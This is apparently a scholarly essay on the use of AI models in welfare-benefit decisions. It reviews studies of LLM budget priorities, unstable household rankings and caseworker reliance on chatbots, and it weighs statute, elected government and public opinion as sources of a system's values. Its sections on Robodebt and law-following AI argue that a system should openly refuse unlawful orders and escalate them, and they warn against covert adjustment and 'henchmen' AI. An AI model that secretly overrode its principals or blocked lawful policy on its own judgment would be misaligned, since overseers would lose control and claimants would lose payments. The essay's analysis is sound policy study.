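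Benavides Cantos and Garrido-Merchán asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek-V3 and Grok-4 to divide a national social budget among 72 items in 12 areas. Each model did this six times for Spain and six times for Germany, 48 runs in all. On average they gave pensions and older people about 15 per cent, compared with 40 to 45 per cent in real European budgets. They gave housing more than four times its real share and employment about twice.

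The researchers conclude that models mirror public debate, in which housing crises get more attention than pensions. That is plausible, but the design of the task could explain much of the result. The prompt described housing shortages in both countries and high youth unemployment in Spain. Only 5 of the 72 items concerned pensions and older people, while 7 concerned housing. A model that spread the money evenly over the items would give pensions 6.9 per cent and housing 9.7 per cent. GPT-4o gave pensions about 8 per cent, and the four models together gave housing between 8 and 9 per cent. The models also had to fund education, justice and the environment, to which the real budgets used in the comparison allocate almost nothing.

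A government may want change, so a proposed budget isn't wrong merely because it differs from the current one. But cutting pensions by two thirds would break promises to people who have already paid for them. Ignoring those promises would be a serious omission in Germany, where contribution is the main ground for a pension.

Only Claude changed its priorities much between the countries. It gave pensions 25.6 per cent in Spain and 19.7 per cent in Germany, where it put health first. Its six answers for Germany ranged from 15 to 26 per cent, so chance may account for some of the difference. GPT-4o and DeepSeek produced almost the same budget for both countries. The American Claude and the Chinese DeepSeek gave the most similar answers, so a model's country of origin didn't predict its priorities. Developers have since replaced all four models. How a model divides a national budget also doesn't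 show how it would decide one person's claim.

In *What Would an LLM Do?*, Le Coz, Liu and colleagues (2025) used policy dilemmas about homelessness in Barcelona, Johannesburg, South Bend in Indiana, and Macau, each with four options. They recruited two local experts in each of the first three cities. GPT-4.1 picked an expert's first choice 50 to 55 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for random guessing. The two experts in a city agreed with each other only 20 to 50 per cent of the time, so the model agreed with them at least as often as they agreed with each other. However, each expert judged only ten local dilemmas, and GPT-4.1 had generated most of them.

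Where GPT-4.1 and the experts disagreed, the model consistently favoured protection from immediate physical danger, while the experts more often chose training, a say in decisions or links with the community. For people living in their cars in South Bend, the model chose a monitored car park and the expert chose grants to turn buildings into homes. In ten further dilemmas that named no city, the model's choice matched the South Bend expert's 60 per cent of the time, the Barcelona expert's 40 per cent and the Johannesburg expert's 20 per cent. These differences may reflect American training text, but with one expert per city they may only reflect three people's opinions. In Johannesburg, telling other models to consider the local context brought their choices closer to the expert's.

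Those dilemmas were all in English. In *CIVICS*, Pistilli, Leidinger and colleagues (2024) gave open models 699 statements in five languages, taken from official and news sources. These included statements on social welfare in German, French, Italian and Turkish. The models' answers varied especially widely on immigration, LGBTQI rights and social welfare, and they refused to answer more often when the statements were in English. Earlier work cited in the paper found that telling a model to answer as someone from a particular country changed its opinions more than translating the question did. A Swedish agency therefore can't assume that prompting a model in Swedish will make its answers reflect Swedish values.

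None of these tests gave a model the same benefit claim in Swedish, German and English, with each country's rules attached, so they can't show whether any model's defaults fit one welfare tradition better than another.

### Rankings that change from run to run

A model also may not consistently rank who should come first. In *Street-Level AI*, Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (2025) used the records of people seeking help with homelessness in St. Louis. They had two small open models compare households in pairs and combined the results into a ranking. They then repeated the process with the same model and households.

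Agreement between the two runs ranged from 0.03 to 0.48, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relation. A family near the top of one list could be far down the other. Questions left unanswered sometimes affected a family's position. The rankings also had almost no relation to the official vulnerability scores, which reflect a public decision to help the most vulnerable first. Privacy rules kept the researchers from sending the records to larger commercial models, so the result can't be applied to those models.

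For a separate task with ten published pairs of households, the researchers could use eight models, including GPT-4. When they showed the models only each household's predicted risk of becoming homeless again, seven favoured households with the lower risk. Spending money this way is defensible if those households will benefit most, but it conflicts with the vulnerability-first policy. With fuller information, the models' choices were mixed and broadly resembled those of untrained people who had done the same exercise.

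The team's later study, *Can LLMs Rank?* (Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues, 2026), separates two faults that an agency might confuse. Within one run, a model can put household A ahead of B, B ahead of C, and C ahead of A. No ranking can respect all three choices. The researchers measure this with a coefficient,

ζ = 1 − (circular triples found / most circular triples possible).

A model contradicts itself within a run when it places household A above B, B above C, and C above A. Five households form ten triples, of which at most five can be circular in this way, so one circular triple lowers the consistency score, ζ, from 1 to 0.8. A model's rankings can also change between runs, which the researchers measure by comparing whole rankings. Across homelessness services and emergency departments, Llama contradicted itself least within a run, while Qwen's rankings changed least between runs. An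 agency that measured only one of these faults might choose the wrong model for its purpose.

Inconsistency wrongs people even if no group suffers more than another. If a household waits longer because of how the software happened to resolve a contradiction, no one could justify the delay to that household. But a consistent model could still be unfair, because it could put the same group last every time.

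### How a suggestion becomes a decision

In most systems that agencies have tried, a person sees the model's output before it affects a claimant. How much this protects claimants depends on whether that person can recognise a bad suggestion. In *LLMs in social services*, Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues (2026) tested this with 125 caseworkers from Los Angeles nonprofits, who help people apply for food aid but do not decide claims. Each answered 45 difficult multiple-choice questions about the rules.

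Caseworkers without help were right 49 per cent of the time. The others saw suggestions from a simulated chatbot, whose accuracy the researchers set between 53 and 100 per cent. Chatbots that were at least 96 per cent accurate raised caseworkers' accuracy by 27 percentage points, which would spare many applicants bad advice.

Wrong suggestions, however, cut caseworkers' accuracy by about two thirds on easy questions, which 75 per cent of unaided caseworkers answered correctly. That estimate is based on only four questions, but accuracy also fell on harder ones.

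Caseworkers also ignored good advice. Once the chatbot was right about 80 per cent of the time, further improvements helped them less and less, a pattern the researchers call an "underreliance plateau". Even with a perfect chatbot, caseworkers got only 65 per cent of the hard questions right. They said they followed its suggestions about 70 per cent of the time, and their impression of its accuracy was almost unrelated to its real accuracy. Their problem was that they couldn't tell which suggestions deserved trust, more than that they were too trusting or too sceptical in general.

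The trial tested rules, not values. But if caseworkers can't spot a wrong answer that they could check in a manual, they seem unlikely to notice that a model consistently gives less weight to people who resigned. Benavides Cantos and Garrido-Merchán cite more direct evidence from two experiments by Fisher and colleagues. After talking to a politically slanted model, people shifted their opinions and their division of a public budget towards the model's position, even when that position went against their own politics.

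A computer's risk estimate can influence people's choices even when the software recommends nothing. *Street-Level AI* describes an earlier experiment in which 458 members of the public chose which homeless households to help. Seeing an estimate of each household's risk moved undecided participants towards helping lower-risk households and strengthened the leanings of the others. Experienced officials might react differently.

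Colorado's trial with unemployment benefits gives some support for that. When someone has quit a job, an official called an adjudicator often has to ask the claimant and the employer for more details. For *Evaluating Generative AI in Benefits Administration*, Magesh, Martin and colleagues (2026) built a system that suggests follow-up topics and drafts the questions. Eight adjudicators worked on 200 past claims, using the system every other week.

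All eight adjudicators called the tool useful, and half thought it saved time. It saved an average of four seconds per draft, which could be due to chance, and the state's quality reviewers saw no overall improvement. Two adjudicators who said they often found new topics wrote better questions with the tool, so it may reduce differences between officials, but this evidence comes from only two people. Adjudicators sent the draft unchanged only 22 per cent of the time and almost never discarded it. They were experienced, were not under pressure from a backlog, and were editing a draft instead of choosing an answer. Any of these might explain why they were more active than the caseworkers in Los Angeles.

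A tool that drafts questions can affect the decision because it influences which facts reach the file. If Maria claimed in Colorado, leaving work to care for a sick relative could count as losing her job through no fault of her own. She would have a chance to show this if the tool drafted a question about how ill her father was, but if it drafted only a question about whether she gave notice, the file would show that she quit without showing why.

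The developers trained the system on 46,000 examples from adjudicators whom managers considered among the most experienced. This choice is sensible, but it also specifies the system's values, because it makes those adjudicators' idea of a relevant question the standard for everyone. The system also raised the average number of questions from 3.8 to 4.3, a small burden, though each extra question is one more that a claimant may fail to answer. The trial compared questionnaires and did not follow claims to a decision, so it can't show whether more eligible people would have been paid.

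### Errors about rules and differences of value

Suppose a chatbot tells a caseworker that an applicant for food aid need not report a cash gift, when the rules require it. A better source or a correction can fix that error. Now suppose the hardship fund's model ranks the woman who resigned below the factory worker, and no rule mentions the cause of hardship. Looking up the rules won't settle whether that ranking is right, so someone with authority has to decide whether blame should count.

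Accuracy tests catch legal mistakes but don't reveal a model's values. A chatbot could match the expert-checked answer to every Los Angeles question while holding almost any view about blame. A model could also share a country's view of fairness and still misread its income limits. An agency therefore needs separate tests for legal accuracy and for values. It also needs a third test for stability, because when a household's rank changes overnight, neither a legal mistake nor a settled preference is the cause.

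A model's default values often lead it to misapply the law. If the law makes the reason for someone's poverty irrelevant, a model that gives less to people who resigned from their jobs is breaking the law, no matter how many people favor doing so. A model that ignores blame also makes a legal error when the law requires an inquiry into fault, as American unemployment insurance does. Whether to favor people who are not at fault is therefore a question of values only where the law leaves it open.

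"Good reason" is harder to classify, because applying this legal phrase to Maria's missed interview means judging what a daughter may reasonably do. A model that tends to treat missed appointments as the claimant's fault could misapply the law here, and its explanation might look like ordinary legal reasoning. To detect this, an agency could give the model pairs of files that differ only in one fact, such as whether the claimant missed the interview because her father fell or because she overslept, and compare the answers with tribunal decisions.

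### Whether a model should judge as people do

Lukk warns against treating a higher score on "deservingness alignment", one of the benchmark's measures, as an achievement, and is strongly concerned about models that penalise people for stigmatised causes of need.

One can argue that the match is a success. A public agency spends other people's money and will lose support if it makes decisions that most people find absurd. The surveys described earlier found that people in different countries rank claimants in much the same order, so a model that follows this order would seldom seem foreign. Caseworkers also distinguish between people who can't comply and people who won't. A model that didn't distinguish a layoff from a resignation would be poor at applying rules that depend on the difference.

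But the measure doesn't show that the models match people. Lukk had no human answers to the same appeals. The score also rises with the size of the gaps, so a model that gave the drinker nothing could score higher than one that reproduced people's judgments exactly. Countries differ more over severity than over the order, so a model with the right order could still be far too harsh for one country and too lenient for another.

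An agency also needs a reason other than popularity to adopt the public's view of people who drink. People prefer claimants like themselves, and equality law already forbids officials to act on much of that preference.

Benefit law often already penalises claimants for blameworthy conduct. In Germany, for example, a claimant who resigned may already have waited longer for her unemployment benefit. If a model then placed her at the back of the queue for a training course because she had resigned, she would be penalised twice for the same act, and a parliament would have debated only the first penalty. People who answer surveys about deservingness are usually not told about penalties the claimant has already received.

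An agency can use the match to predict that a commercial model will probably penalise self-caused need unless something stops it, and to decide where to look for the effect. Penalising such need by default is an error in benefit decisions wherever the law treats the cause of need as irrelevant. If the law makes fault a condition, the model should apply the statute's test of fault, which may excuse Maria even if most people would not.

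## Statute and elected government as the source of the system's values

Statute can settle whether a model should count blame against a claimant, so it is tempting to let statute settle every other question of value too. The argument for doing so has four steps:

1. Citizens disagree about who should get help and on what terms, and elections are the fair way to settle such disagreements.
2. The statutes that elected representatives pass record the settlement.
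3. Public officials, and the tools they use, should carry out that settlement and not put other values in its place.
4. An AI system that handles claims should therefore serve the law in force and have no view of its own.

In *Law and Disagreement* (1999), the legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron argued that voting deserves this authority because people who disagree about justice still need a common rule, and majority voting gives each of them an equal say in choosing it. A caseworker who refuses to apply sanctions he dislikes in effect votes twice, since he already had his say at the election. A company that trains a language model may have no vote in the country, so its claim to choose the rule is weaker still.

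O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Law-Following AI*, argue similarly about AI agents in general. They concede that the law's legitimacy is imperfect, but think that no other single source of values is more legitimate in a republic. People also largely agree on where to find the law, and courts can settle disputes about its meaning, but no equivalent authority exists for ethics. As a warning about the alternative, they cite Google's Gemini, which in 2024 produced racially diverse pictures of German soldiers from 1943 after the company tuned it to show a variety of people. Critics took this as a sign that AI products reflect their makers' politics.

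One objection is that elections seldom settle anything as specific as the penalty for a missed interview, since voters choose a party for its policies on tax, hospitals and much else. Waldron's argument requires only that voters have an equal say in a procedure that can change sanctions, not that they have an opinion on them. Because the statute's authority doesn't depend on what voters think of it, it binds the agency even if most would dislike it, but it is also poor evidence of their views.

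### Gaps in the statute and codes with several traditions

The claim that statutes record a settlement is harder to defend. Legislators sometimes write "good reason" because they can't agree on anything more exact, which leaves officials to resolve the disagreement. Suppose the law on sanctions has two stated aims, to encourage work and to support family life. Its wording doesn't mention fathers, and a model that follows the aims instead must decide which mattered more on the morning Maria's father fell.

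Lawyers can interpret a statute by its purpose (purposivism) or by its wording (textualism). O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI*, ask which approach a system should use, and point out that legal rules contain choices about who gains and who loses. Instructing a system to follow the law doesn't settle which approach it should use or who should gain and lose.

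Defenders of the argument can reply that lawyers have always filled gaps in the law using regulations, tribunal decisions and published guidance. If tribunals have excused carers in emergencies, the system should excuse Maria. These sources settle many gaps, perhaps most. Where tribunals disagree or nobody has faced the situation before, the system can refer the case to an official with authority to decide. But then the system needs no view of its own only because somebody else has formed one and written it down.

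A single code may also contain several traditions, as British social security does. Ronald Dworkin argued in *Law's Empire* (1986) that judges should, as far as possible, read the law as the expression of one coherent set of principles. This approach is risky for claims software. Suppose a worker applies for unemployment insurance two weeks late, and the law allows backdating "where reasonable". Under a contributory tradition she has already paid for those two weeks, while under a needs-based one it matters whether she managed without the money. A system that looked for one principle across the whole code could consider her need even though legislators based the benefit on contributions. It would do better to fill each gap from the rules and purposes of the same benefit, which would preserve the inconsistencies that elected representatives wrote into the code.

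### Residents without a vote

Most countries reserve national elections for citizens. A nurse who moved from India to Germany two years ago pays contributions and must obey benefit rules that she had no part in choosing. In 1990 Germany's constitutional court struck down laws in two states that would have let foreigners vote in local elections, although EU citizens have since gained that right. New Zealand lets permanent residents vote in national elections after a year. The political philosopher Michael Walzer argued in *Spheres of Justice* (1983) that a state that admits foreign workers and governs them without offering citizenship tyrannizes them. Waldron's reason for obeying the result doesn't apply to the nurse, because she had no equal say.

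Non-citizens generally can't vote for the government that sets the system's values, and some replies to this objection are only partly convincing. One is that immigrants chose to move and may become citizens later, but refugees had much less choice and may also wait years for citizenship. Another is that children can't vote either, but nearly all of them will be able to one day.

A better reply is that the newcomer hasn't authorised anyone else either. If an AI system ignored the statute for her sake, it would apply the developer's values, and she would still have no vote. Her lack of a vote is therefore no reason to depart from clear law, but it matters where a statute lets the agency treat newcomers either strictly or leniently. A minister has less justification for strictness when newcomers couldn't vote in the election. Human rights law also limits what a majority may do to them.

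### Robodebt and the unlawful instruction

People who argue from democratic authority treat the law and the elected government as one source of values. The law usually matches what the government wants, because a government with a majority can change a law it dislikes. But changing a law takes time and attracts publicity, and ministers may prefer to avoid both.

Australia's Robodebt scheme, which raised welfare debts by averaging people's yearly income, shows how statute and the aims of an elected government can diverge. In 2014 lawyers in the Department of Social Services advised that averaging might not comply with social security law. In a February 2015 brief, officials warned their minister, Scott Morrison, that "legislative change would also be needed", as James Cook University's *Justice for Robodebt* records. Morrison had made clear that he wanted savings without new legislation. According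 to Crikey (2023), the Royal Commission identified this as a reason the agency's advice stopped being candid. In March a cabinet committee approved the scheme based on a proposal that mentioned neither averaging nor the legal obstacle.

The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) later examined six people whom the Royal Commission had referred to it. It found that two officials had engaged in serious corrupt conduct, one by intentionally misleading the Department of Social Services while the proposal was being prepared, and the other by intentionally misleading the Ombudsman in 2017. It concluded that the remaining four, including Morrison, had not acted corruptly.

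In this conflict, the democratic argument supports the statute, because Parliament had passed it in public and could have amended it, whereas the scheme bypassed Parliament. A minister can't claim Parliament's authority for an order that breaks a law Parliament passed.

In May 2017, a law-abiding AI system that relied on the agency's files would probably have approved averaging as lawful. The files would have contained a recent internal advice in favour and a report by the Ombudsman, who had found the scheme consistent with the law. The Royal Commission later found that the advice was wrong and that its author had been under pressure. Some tribunal members were already rejecting averaged debts, but the tribunal did not publish decisions at that level. A system that compared the scheme with the statute would have had a better chance of noticing the problem, because the law required income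 to be tested fortnight by fortnight.

A system therefore needs the statute, the rulings that went against the agency and all the legal advice, including drafts. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that the department either finalise a draft advice within three months or record why it had not, and that the tribunal's successor publish significant decisions. The system should also raise problems nobody has asked about. If it answered only the question it received, it would have the same fault as the department's former principal legal officer, who told the Commission that her role did not extend to risks beyond the question put to her, according to Lawyers Weekly's *Compromised in-house lawyers condemned in robodebt report*.

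If the system concludes that an instruction is probably unlawful, it should refuse openly, give its reasons to the official responsible and alert somebody outside that official's chain of command, such as an auditor. It should not secretly adjust the results, because no court or voter could then check what it had done. Stopping work isn't always safe. Pausing debt letters for a month delays money the agency can still collect, but pausing payments for that long could cause claimants to lose their homes. During a dispute, the system should go back to the last rule that everyone accepts as lawful.

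### Obedience, professional values and refusal

Civil servants faced these conflicts long before governments used computers. In his lecture *Politics as a Vocation* (1919), the German sociologist Max Weber argued that an official's honour lies in carrying out orders "exactly as if the order agreed with his own conviction", while the politician takes personal responsibility for the policy. Weber's official objects first and obeys only if his superior insists, so he is not a model for a machine that simply obeys. Weber also held that officials in a modern state owe obedience to an impersonal legal order rather than to their superior as a person, which gives little support to anyone who helps a minister get around the law.

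Under German civil service law, an official who doubts that an order is lawful must tell his superior and, if the superior insists, go one level higher. If the higher superior confirms the order, the official must carry it out but is no longer responsible for it, and he can demand the confirmation in writing. He must still refuse if the order violates human dignity or would make him commit an offence he can recognise as one.

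Mulgan (2024), in *Ten lessons for public servants from Robodebt*, is stricter, holding that Australian public servants must resist any unlawful direction, though on policy they may state their disagreement firmly and then comply. The German procedure might not have stopped Robodebt, but it could have put a senior official's name on a written order. Mulgan notes that many key meetings and decisions went unrecorded. An AI system could combine the two approaches by refusing clearly unlawful orders and requiring signed confirmation of doubtful ones.

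A different account gives officials values of their own. Heath (2020), in *The Machinery of Government*, argues that civil servants do more than carry out politicians' decisions, because modern states delegate so much rule-making to them. He considers three models of accountability, in which officials answer to their superiors (hierarchical), to the public (popular) or to the standards of their profession (vocational). According to the summary in Verret-Hamelin (2021), *La vocation libérale du bureaucrate*, Heath holds that an administration with wide discretion can be legitimate if it protects the founding principles of liberalism. By liberalism he means the political philosophy of individual freedom and equality, which people in all three welfare traditions can accept.

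Professional values work well as a guide to conduct but less well as a guide to who should get help. Supporters of any party have reason to want an honest and impartial system that keeps proper records, so "no view of its own" can't mean having no values at all. But people disagree about what welfare is for. In *Three Normative Models of the Welfare State* (2011), Heath favoured seeing the welfare state mainly as a remedy for market failures, such as private insurers' inability to cover unemployment. Someone who thinks benefits exist to make people more equal would disagree, so an official who applied Heath's view as a neutral standard would be taking a side. An AI system also has no profession to learn from, so its "vocation" would be whatever its developer or the agency had trained into it.

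Officials who can't accept a policy may resign, but the political theorist Dennis Thompson warned in 1985 that if every objector leaves, only people who never object remain. *Frank and fearless advice in the robodebt royal commission final report* (Macdonald, 2023) reports that some public servants who raised concerns about Robodebt felt silenced and left; the scheme continued after they had gone. Software can't resign, so it needs a way to refuse while in service.

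### Law-following AI and its critics

*Law-Following AI* proposes that governments use only AI agents designed to refuse illegal acts, even when the person in charge wants them. It calls agents without this constraint "AI henchmen". Part of its argument is that the remedies are weak once an AI has broken the law. In one of its examples, a prison warden forges a note to stop a prisoner's medicine, and the missed doses permanently damage the prisoner's eyesight. The prisoner can sue the warden. If an AI warden had done the same, he might have nobody to sue, because the software isn't a legal person and the state may be immune. A welfare claimant is better protected than the prisoner because she can usually appeal to a tribunal, but the threat of prosecution or dismissal would not deter software from wrongly stopping her payments.

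O'Keefe and colleagues acknowledge that the proposal leaves hard questions open. When the law is unclear, a system might predict how a court would rule, though it must not assume that evidence will be hidden or a judge bribed. But some legal questions never reach a court, and few claimants will litigate over a 10 per cent cut. In the United States, the president can issue interpretations of the law that bind the executive branch, so a system that refused to follow one might be exceeding its authority.

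Critics also worry about software that enforces the law too thoroughly. Rozenshtein (2025), in *The Unitary Artificial Executive*, argues that legislators set harsh penalties expecting officials to overlook minor cases. Suppose 10,000 claimants a month miss an interview without a good reason and caseworkers penalise 4,000 of them. If software penalised all 10,000, the law would in effect become harsher, penalising two and a half times as many people, without a vote in parliament. One answer is that legislators would then see the law's full effect and could soften it. But claimants would lose money in the meantime, and they have little influence over what parliament debates.

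Acts that are harmless when a person does them can also do damage when software does them constantly, as *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) points out. For example, a caseworker who asks for an extra payslip does little harm, but a system that lawfully asked every claimant for one each week would drive many off the benefit.

Some participants at the 2025 workshop suggested treating an AI system as a fiduciary, someone legally bound to act in other people's interests, with duties to a wide range of people, possibly including the general public. This could make the system more considerate than one told only to obey the law. But in a benefit office it would have to weigh the claimant's interests against the taxpayer's, and the three traditions disagree about how to do that.

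The law is therefore better at limiting what a system may do than at guiding its remaining choices. *Law-Following AI* likewise doesn't present the law as the only constraint an AI agent needs.

### One system in place of thousands of officials

Harry Truman joked that Eisenhower, used to the army, would give orders as president and find that nothing happened. Career officials can delay, misread or quietly resist instructions, and no leader can supervise millions of decisions. Rozenshtein thinks AI could remove this limit. A government could train a model on the president's speeches and orders and have it apply his presumed preferences everywhere, including to matters he has never thought about. In a benefit agency, such a system could apply a minister's opinion of people who miss appointments to every unclear case as soon as he expressed it.

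The democratic argument for having the system follow a leader's presumed opinion is that voters elected the leader and nobody elected the caseworkers. Rozenshtein replies that the friction caseworkers create may be what protects people from tyranny. The argument from democratic authority suggests a narrower reply, because it gives authority to what representatives enact, and a minister's presumed opinion has not been enacted.

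O'Keefe, Rozenshtein and Winter (2026), in *Executive Branch AI and the Rule of Law*, describe other safeguards that could disappear if software replaced human staff. American officials who refuse to break the law have some protection from dismissal, and officials have exposed many scandals by talking to the press or to Congress. Software would not refuse to break the law or expose wrongdoing unless somebody designed it to, and it could act before a court had time to intervene.

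An unlawful scheme is more likely to be exposed when more people know about it. Suppose 500 officials know and each independently has a 1 per cent chance of exposing it. The chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or more than 99 per cent. A single system with the same 1 per cent chance would almost certainly not expose it. Real officials aren't independent, however, because they share managers and fears. Robodebt ran for years although many people inside government knew of the doubts about it.

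A well-designed system could be more dependable than the staff it replaced, because it would keep refusing unlawful orders no matter how often they were given. But anyone who could change its settings could remove that protection from every case at once. A single mistake about the law could also lead it to block a lawful policy across the country. Who controls changes to the system matters at least as much as the values it starts with.

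### A new government tightens sanctions overnight

Suppose a party wins an election after promising to be tougher on people who miss interviews. The law allows benefit cuts of up to 30 per cent, and the agency normally imposes 10 per cent for a first absence. On his first evening in office, the new minister announces four changes, all of which the agency's engineers could make by midnight.

| Announced change | Who has the power to make it | When the system should change |
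|---|---|---|
| A first absence normally costs 30 per cent | The minister, through guidance | When the published guidance takes effect |
| A second absence costs 60 per cent | Parliament | When an amendment takes effect |
| Caring for a relative is never a "good reason" | Parliament, because courts interpret the present wording | When an amendment takes effect |
| All this applies to absences last month | Parliament, if human rights law allows it at all | Not on the minister's word |

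The minister is entitled to the first change because the law leaves the size of the cut open and voters have just chosen him to use that freedom. But his guidance can set only a starting point, because banning smaller cuts would take away a choice that the law gives officials in each case.

Several people should have to approve the change. The minister signs the instruction. A government lawyer states in writing whether it needs legislation, as the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme recommended for new budget proposals. A named official then tests the new version on, say, 2,000 recent absences to see whose payments would fall and whether any result is unlawful, before releasing it. Frontline staff and claimants' organisations see those results, since they may spot problems the lawyer and engineers miss. An outside auditor keeps a copy of both the old and new versions. The company that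 supplies the model should have no veto, because it has no right to write policy or to block a lawful one.

The minister could object that unelected staff are obstructing the election result. He has a point, because a permanent civil service exists to serve governments of different parties, as Pemberton (2020) says of the British one. A model trained on decisions made under the previous government could also keep recommending 10 per cent after its instructions had changed. The test on old cases protects the minister too, because it shows whether the system is applying his policy.

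Parliament could answer the objection by fixing the waiting period in advance, at perhaps two weeks, and applying it equally to a government that wanted to soften sanctions. But in a pandemic, waiting two weeks to raise payments could do more harm than paying some people too much. An exception for emergency payments would favour generosity over caution, so parliament should decide on it openly before anyone needs it.

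If Maria missed her interview the day before the announcement, the office should decide her case under the rules in force when she missed it, even if nobody opens her file until a week later.

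## National tradition, public opinion, claimants and human rights as rival sources

The statute, the tribunals and the minister's guidance may all fail to address whether a father's fall excuses a missed interview. The system handling Maria's case will still favour one answer, so its values on that point have to come from somewhere else. The agency could draw them from the country's welfare tradition, public opinion, claimants or human rights.

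In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020), Iason Gabriel, a philosopher at Google DeepMind, asks how people who disagree about values can choose principles for AI, and who has the right to choose. He argues that even someone who found the true moral theory could not prove it to everyone else, so building it into a powerful technology would mean imposing it on people who reasonably reject it. He looks instead for principles that people can accept as fair, perhaps each for their own reasons, while still disagreeing about morality. The philosopher John Rawls called this kind of agreement an overlapping consensus.

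A benefit office can't avoid imposing rules on people, since a claimant who loses will often reject the rule behind the decision. But the office can still owe her a reason she might accept if she were in someone else's position, not just the explanation that the software came with that rule.

### Shared meanings and disputes within a country

Michael Walzer's *Spheres of Justice* contains the best-known argument for following a society's own tradition. Walzer holds that nobody can say how to distribute a good fairly without knowing what it means to the people who share it. Ancient Athens paid for public baths and gymnasiums but had nothing like unemployment insurance. Medieval Europe organised pastoral care for everybody but left medical care largely to those who could pay. In his view, both communities provided for needs as their members understood them.

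If he is right, claims software should treat a German pension as something people have earned and a Swedish child benefit as something all resident families share, because that is what those benefits mean in those countries. The British, German and Danish focus groups give this some support.

Ronald Dworkin attacked Walzer's argument in a 1983 review of the book, writing that "justice is our critic not our mirror." He argued that people who disagree about justice are usually disagreeing about what a good means, so they have no shared meaning to consult. One of his examples was American medicine. Walzer thought Americans' existing commitment to medical care implied care for everyone who needed it. But Americans also let rich people buy more of it, and Dworkin saw no reason to call one practice the country's real understanding and the other a departure from it.

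Disagreement within a country is a serious problem for an agency that wants its AI to follow national tradition, because someone has to write the tradition down first. Participants disagreed about state pensions even within the German and Danish focus groups. An official who summarised either country's tradition in a page of instructions would be taking one side of a current dispute and presenting it as the national tradition.

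Walzer anticipated part of this objection, writing that where members disagree about a good, a just society must be faithful to the disagreement and provide institutions in which people can express and settle it. This is a good reply, but it changes what the agency should do. The system would flag that the country disagrees about carers and pass Maria's case to people with authority to decide, rather than apply the tradition's answer. Tradition is then mainly useful as evidence of what legislators meant a particular benefit to achieve.

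The British political theorist David Miller connects each principle of justice to a kind of relationship in *Principles of Social Justice* (1999), which can help explain why one country holds several principles. Members of a close community, such as a family, owe each other help according to need. People who cooperate for mutual advantage, as colleagues do, deserve a return on what they contribute. Citizens owe each other equal status. Maria has all these relationships, so she can consistently think that her unemployment insurance should depend on her contributions and that her vote should not.

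It can be unclear, however, which kind of relationship a benefit involves. Unemployment insurance looks like an arrangement for mutual advantage because members contribute to it, but also like a promise between citizens because the state makes membership compulsory and covers the deficits. Legislators often resolve the question when they choose how to finance a benefit and whom to cover. Where they have mixed the principles, Miller's theory helps whoever drafts the instructions identify what people disagree about, but not decide who is right.

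### Relativism and pluralism

The claim that Germany and Sweden are each entitled to their own system can express two different views. A relativist means that the Swedish rule is right in Sweden because Swedes believe in it, and that no further question about its rightness makes sense. A pluralist, in the sense associated with the philosopher Isaiah Berlin, means that need, contribution and equal standing are real reasons in both countries, that no system can fully satisfy all of them, and that countries can reasonably rank them differently.

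Relativists and pluralists disagree when a tradition is cruel. Suppose most people in a country have always believed that Roma families deserve no help with housing, and an agency builds this belief into its software. A relativist has no grounds to object, but a pluralist does, because a Roma family's need is as real as anyone else's and a reasonable ranking of values must give it some weight.

Relativism gives tolerance no special support, although people are often drawn to it because it seems tolerant. If Swedes believed that everyone should live by Swedish rules, a relativist would have to say that imposing those rules was right in Sweden. Relativism is also unclear about what to do in a mixed population. The Indian nurse in Germany belongs to a people with its own ideas about family duty, and the rule "follow the local tradition" doesn't specify whether the relevant locals are her neighbours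 or her relatives.

Gabriel gives three reasons why AI can't rely on each society's own principles of justice alone. First, some of those principles are oppressive, and controlling a territory doesn't give a government the right to use AI however it likes. Second, decent groups with different moral views still come into conflict. Third, advanced AI may be a global technology that is hard to divide by country. The first reason matters most for benefit software, because an agency can usually write separate instructions for its own country, and most of its decisions affect people who live there.

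An insurance fund may be applying a reasonable rule when it refuses Maria because she is four months short of contributions. Under pluralism, unlike relativism, her need is still a reason to help her, so the fund should tell her in the refusal letter about any benefit that depends on need.

An agency that pays at one level of doubt and refuses at another has acted on some ratio of harms, even if it believes no exact ratio exists. Some pluralists deny that values can be compared on a common scale, which seems to rule out the threshold formula and its ratio. But pluralists have more reason to insist that the agency publish the ratio it acted on, because reasonable people could have chosen a different one.

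### What opinion surveys can settle

A survey can cover the exact question the law leaves open, count each adult once and include residents who cannot vote. Public opinion might therefore seem a more democratic guide to filling a gap in the rules than an official's reading of an old statute.

*Automation scenarios* (Kaun, Larsson and Masso, 2024) reports the survey that bears most directly on AI and welfare traditions. The survey was carried out in autumn 2021 and covered 4,501 people: 2,001 in Germany, 1,500 in Estonia and 1,000 in Sweden. Respondents read about three invented systems. One sorted job seekers into groups for training and support using a 20-item questionnaire. Another estimated a child's risk of harm at home. The third used facial recognition to help police stop suspects, and often picked out the wrong people. Respondents rated statements about each system, and the researchers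 used these ratings to calculate a score from 1 (most negative) to 4 (most positive).

| System | Estonia | Germany | Sweden | Effect size of country |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting job seekers | 2.27 | 2.47 | 2.35 | 0.03 |
| Estimating risk to children | 2.85 | 2.79 | 2.90 | 0.01 |
| Facial recognition | 2.83 | 2.71 | 2.67 | 0.01 |

An effect size of 0.03 means, roughly, that the country people lived in accounted for 3 per cent of the variation in their answers. The widest gap in the table is between Germans and Estonians on sorting job seekers. If the answers followed a bell curve, a randomly chosen German would be more favourable than a randomly chosen Estonian about 59 times in 100, compared with 50 if the countries were identical. A designer could therefore infer very little about a person's opinion from nationality alone.

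Kaun and colleagues nevertheless attribute the differences to each country's institutions. They say that Germans in a corporatist system associate automation with surveillance and so prefer its mildest use, Swedes trust their social services and care strongly about children's rights, and Estonians take pride in their digital state. These explanations are plausible, but the researchers described their approach as exploratory, and similar explanations could have fitted different results. A later book by Kaun and Masso also draws on a survey of 4,501 people in these countries. In *Book review*, Assem Hemmat (2025) objects that the book risks romanticising an older welfare state by relying on Esping-Andersen's typology.

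Respondents with more trust in institutions tended to be less favourable to all three systems, though not every result was statistically significant. This contradicts a common assumption about the Nordic countries, that people who trust the state are more relaxed about automation. The finding is hard to interpret because the analysis also adjusted for whether people thought automation suitable for public services in general, but it does not support the idea that agencies in high-trust countries have public permission to automate.

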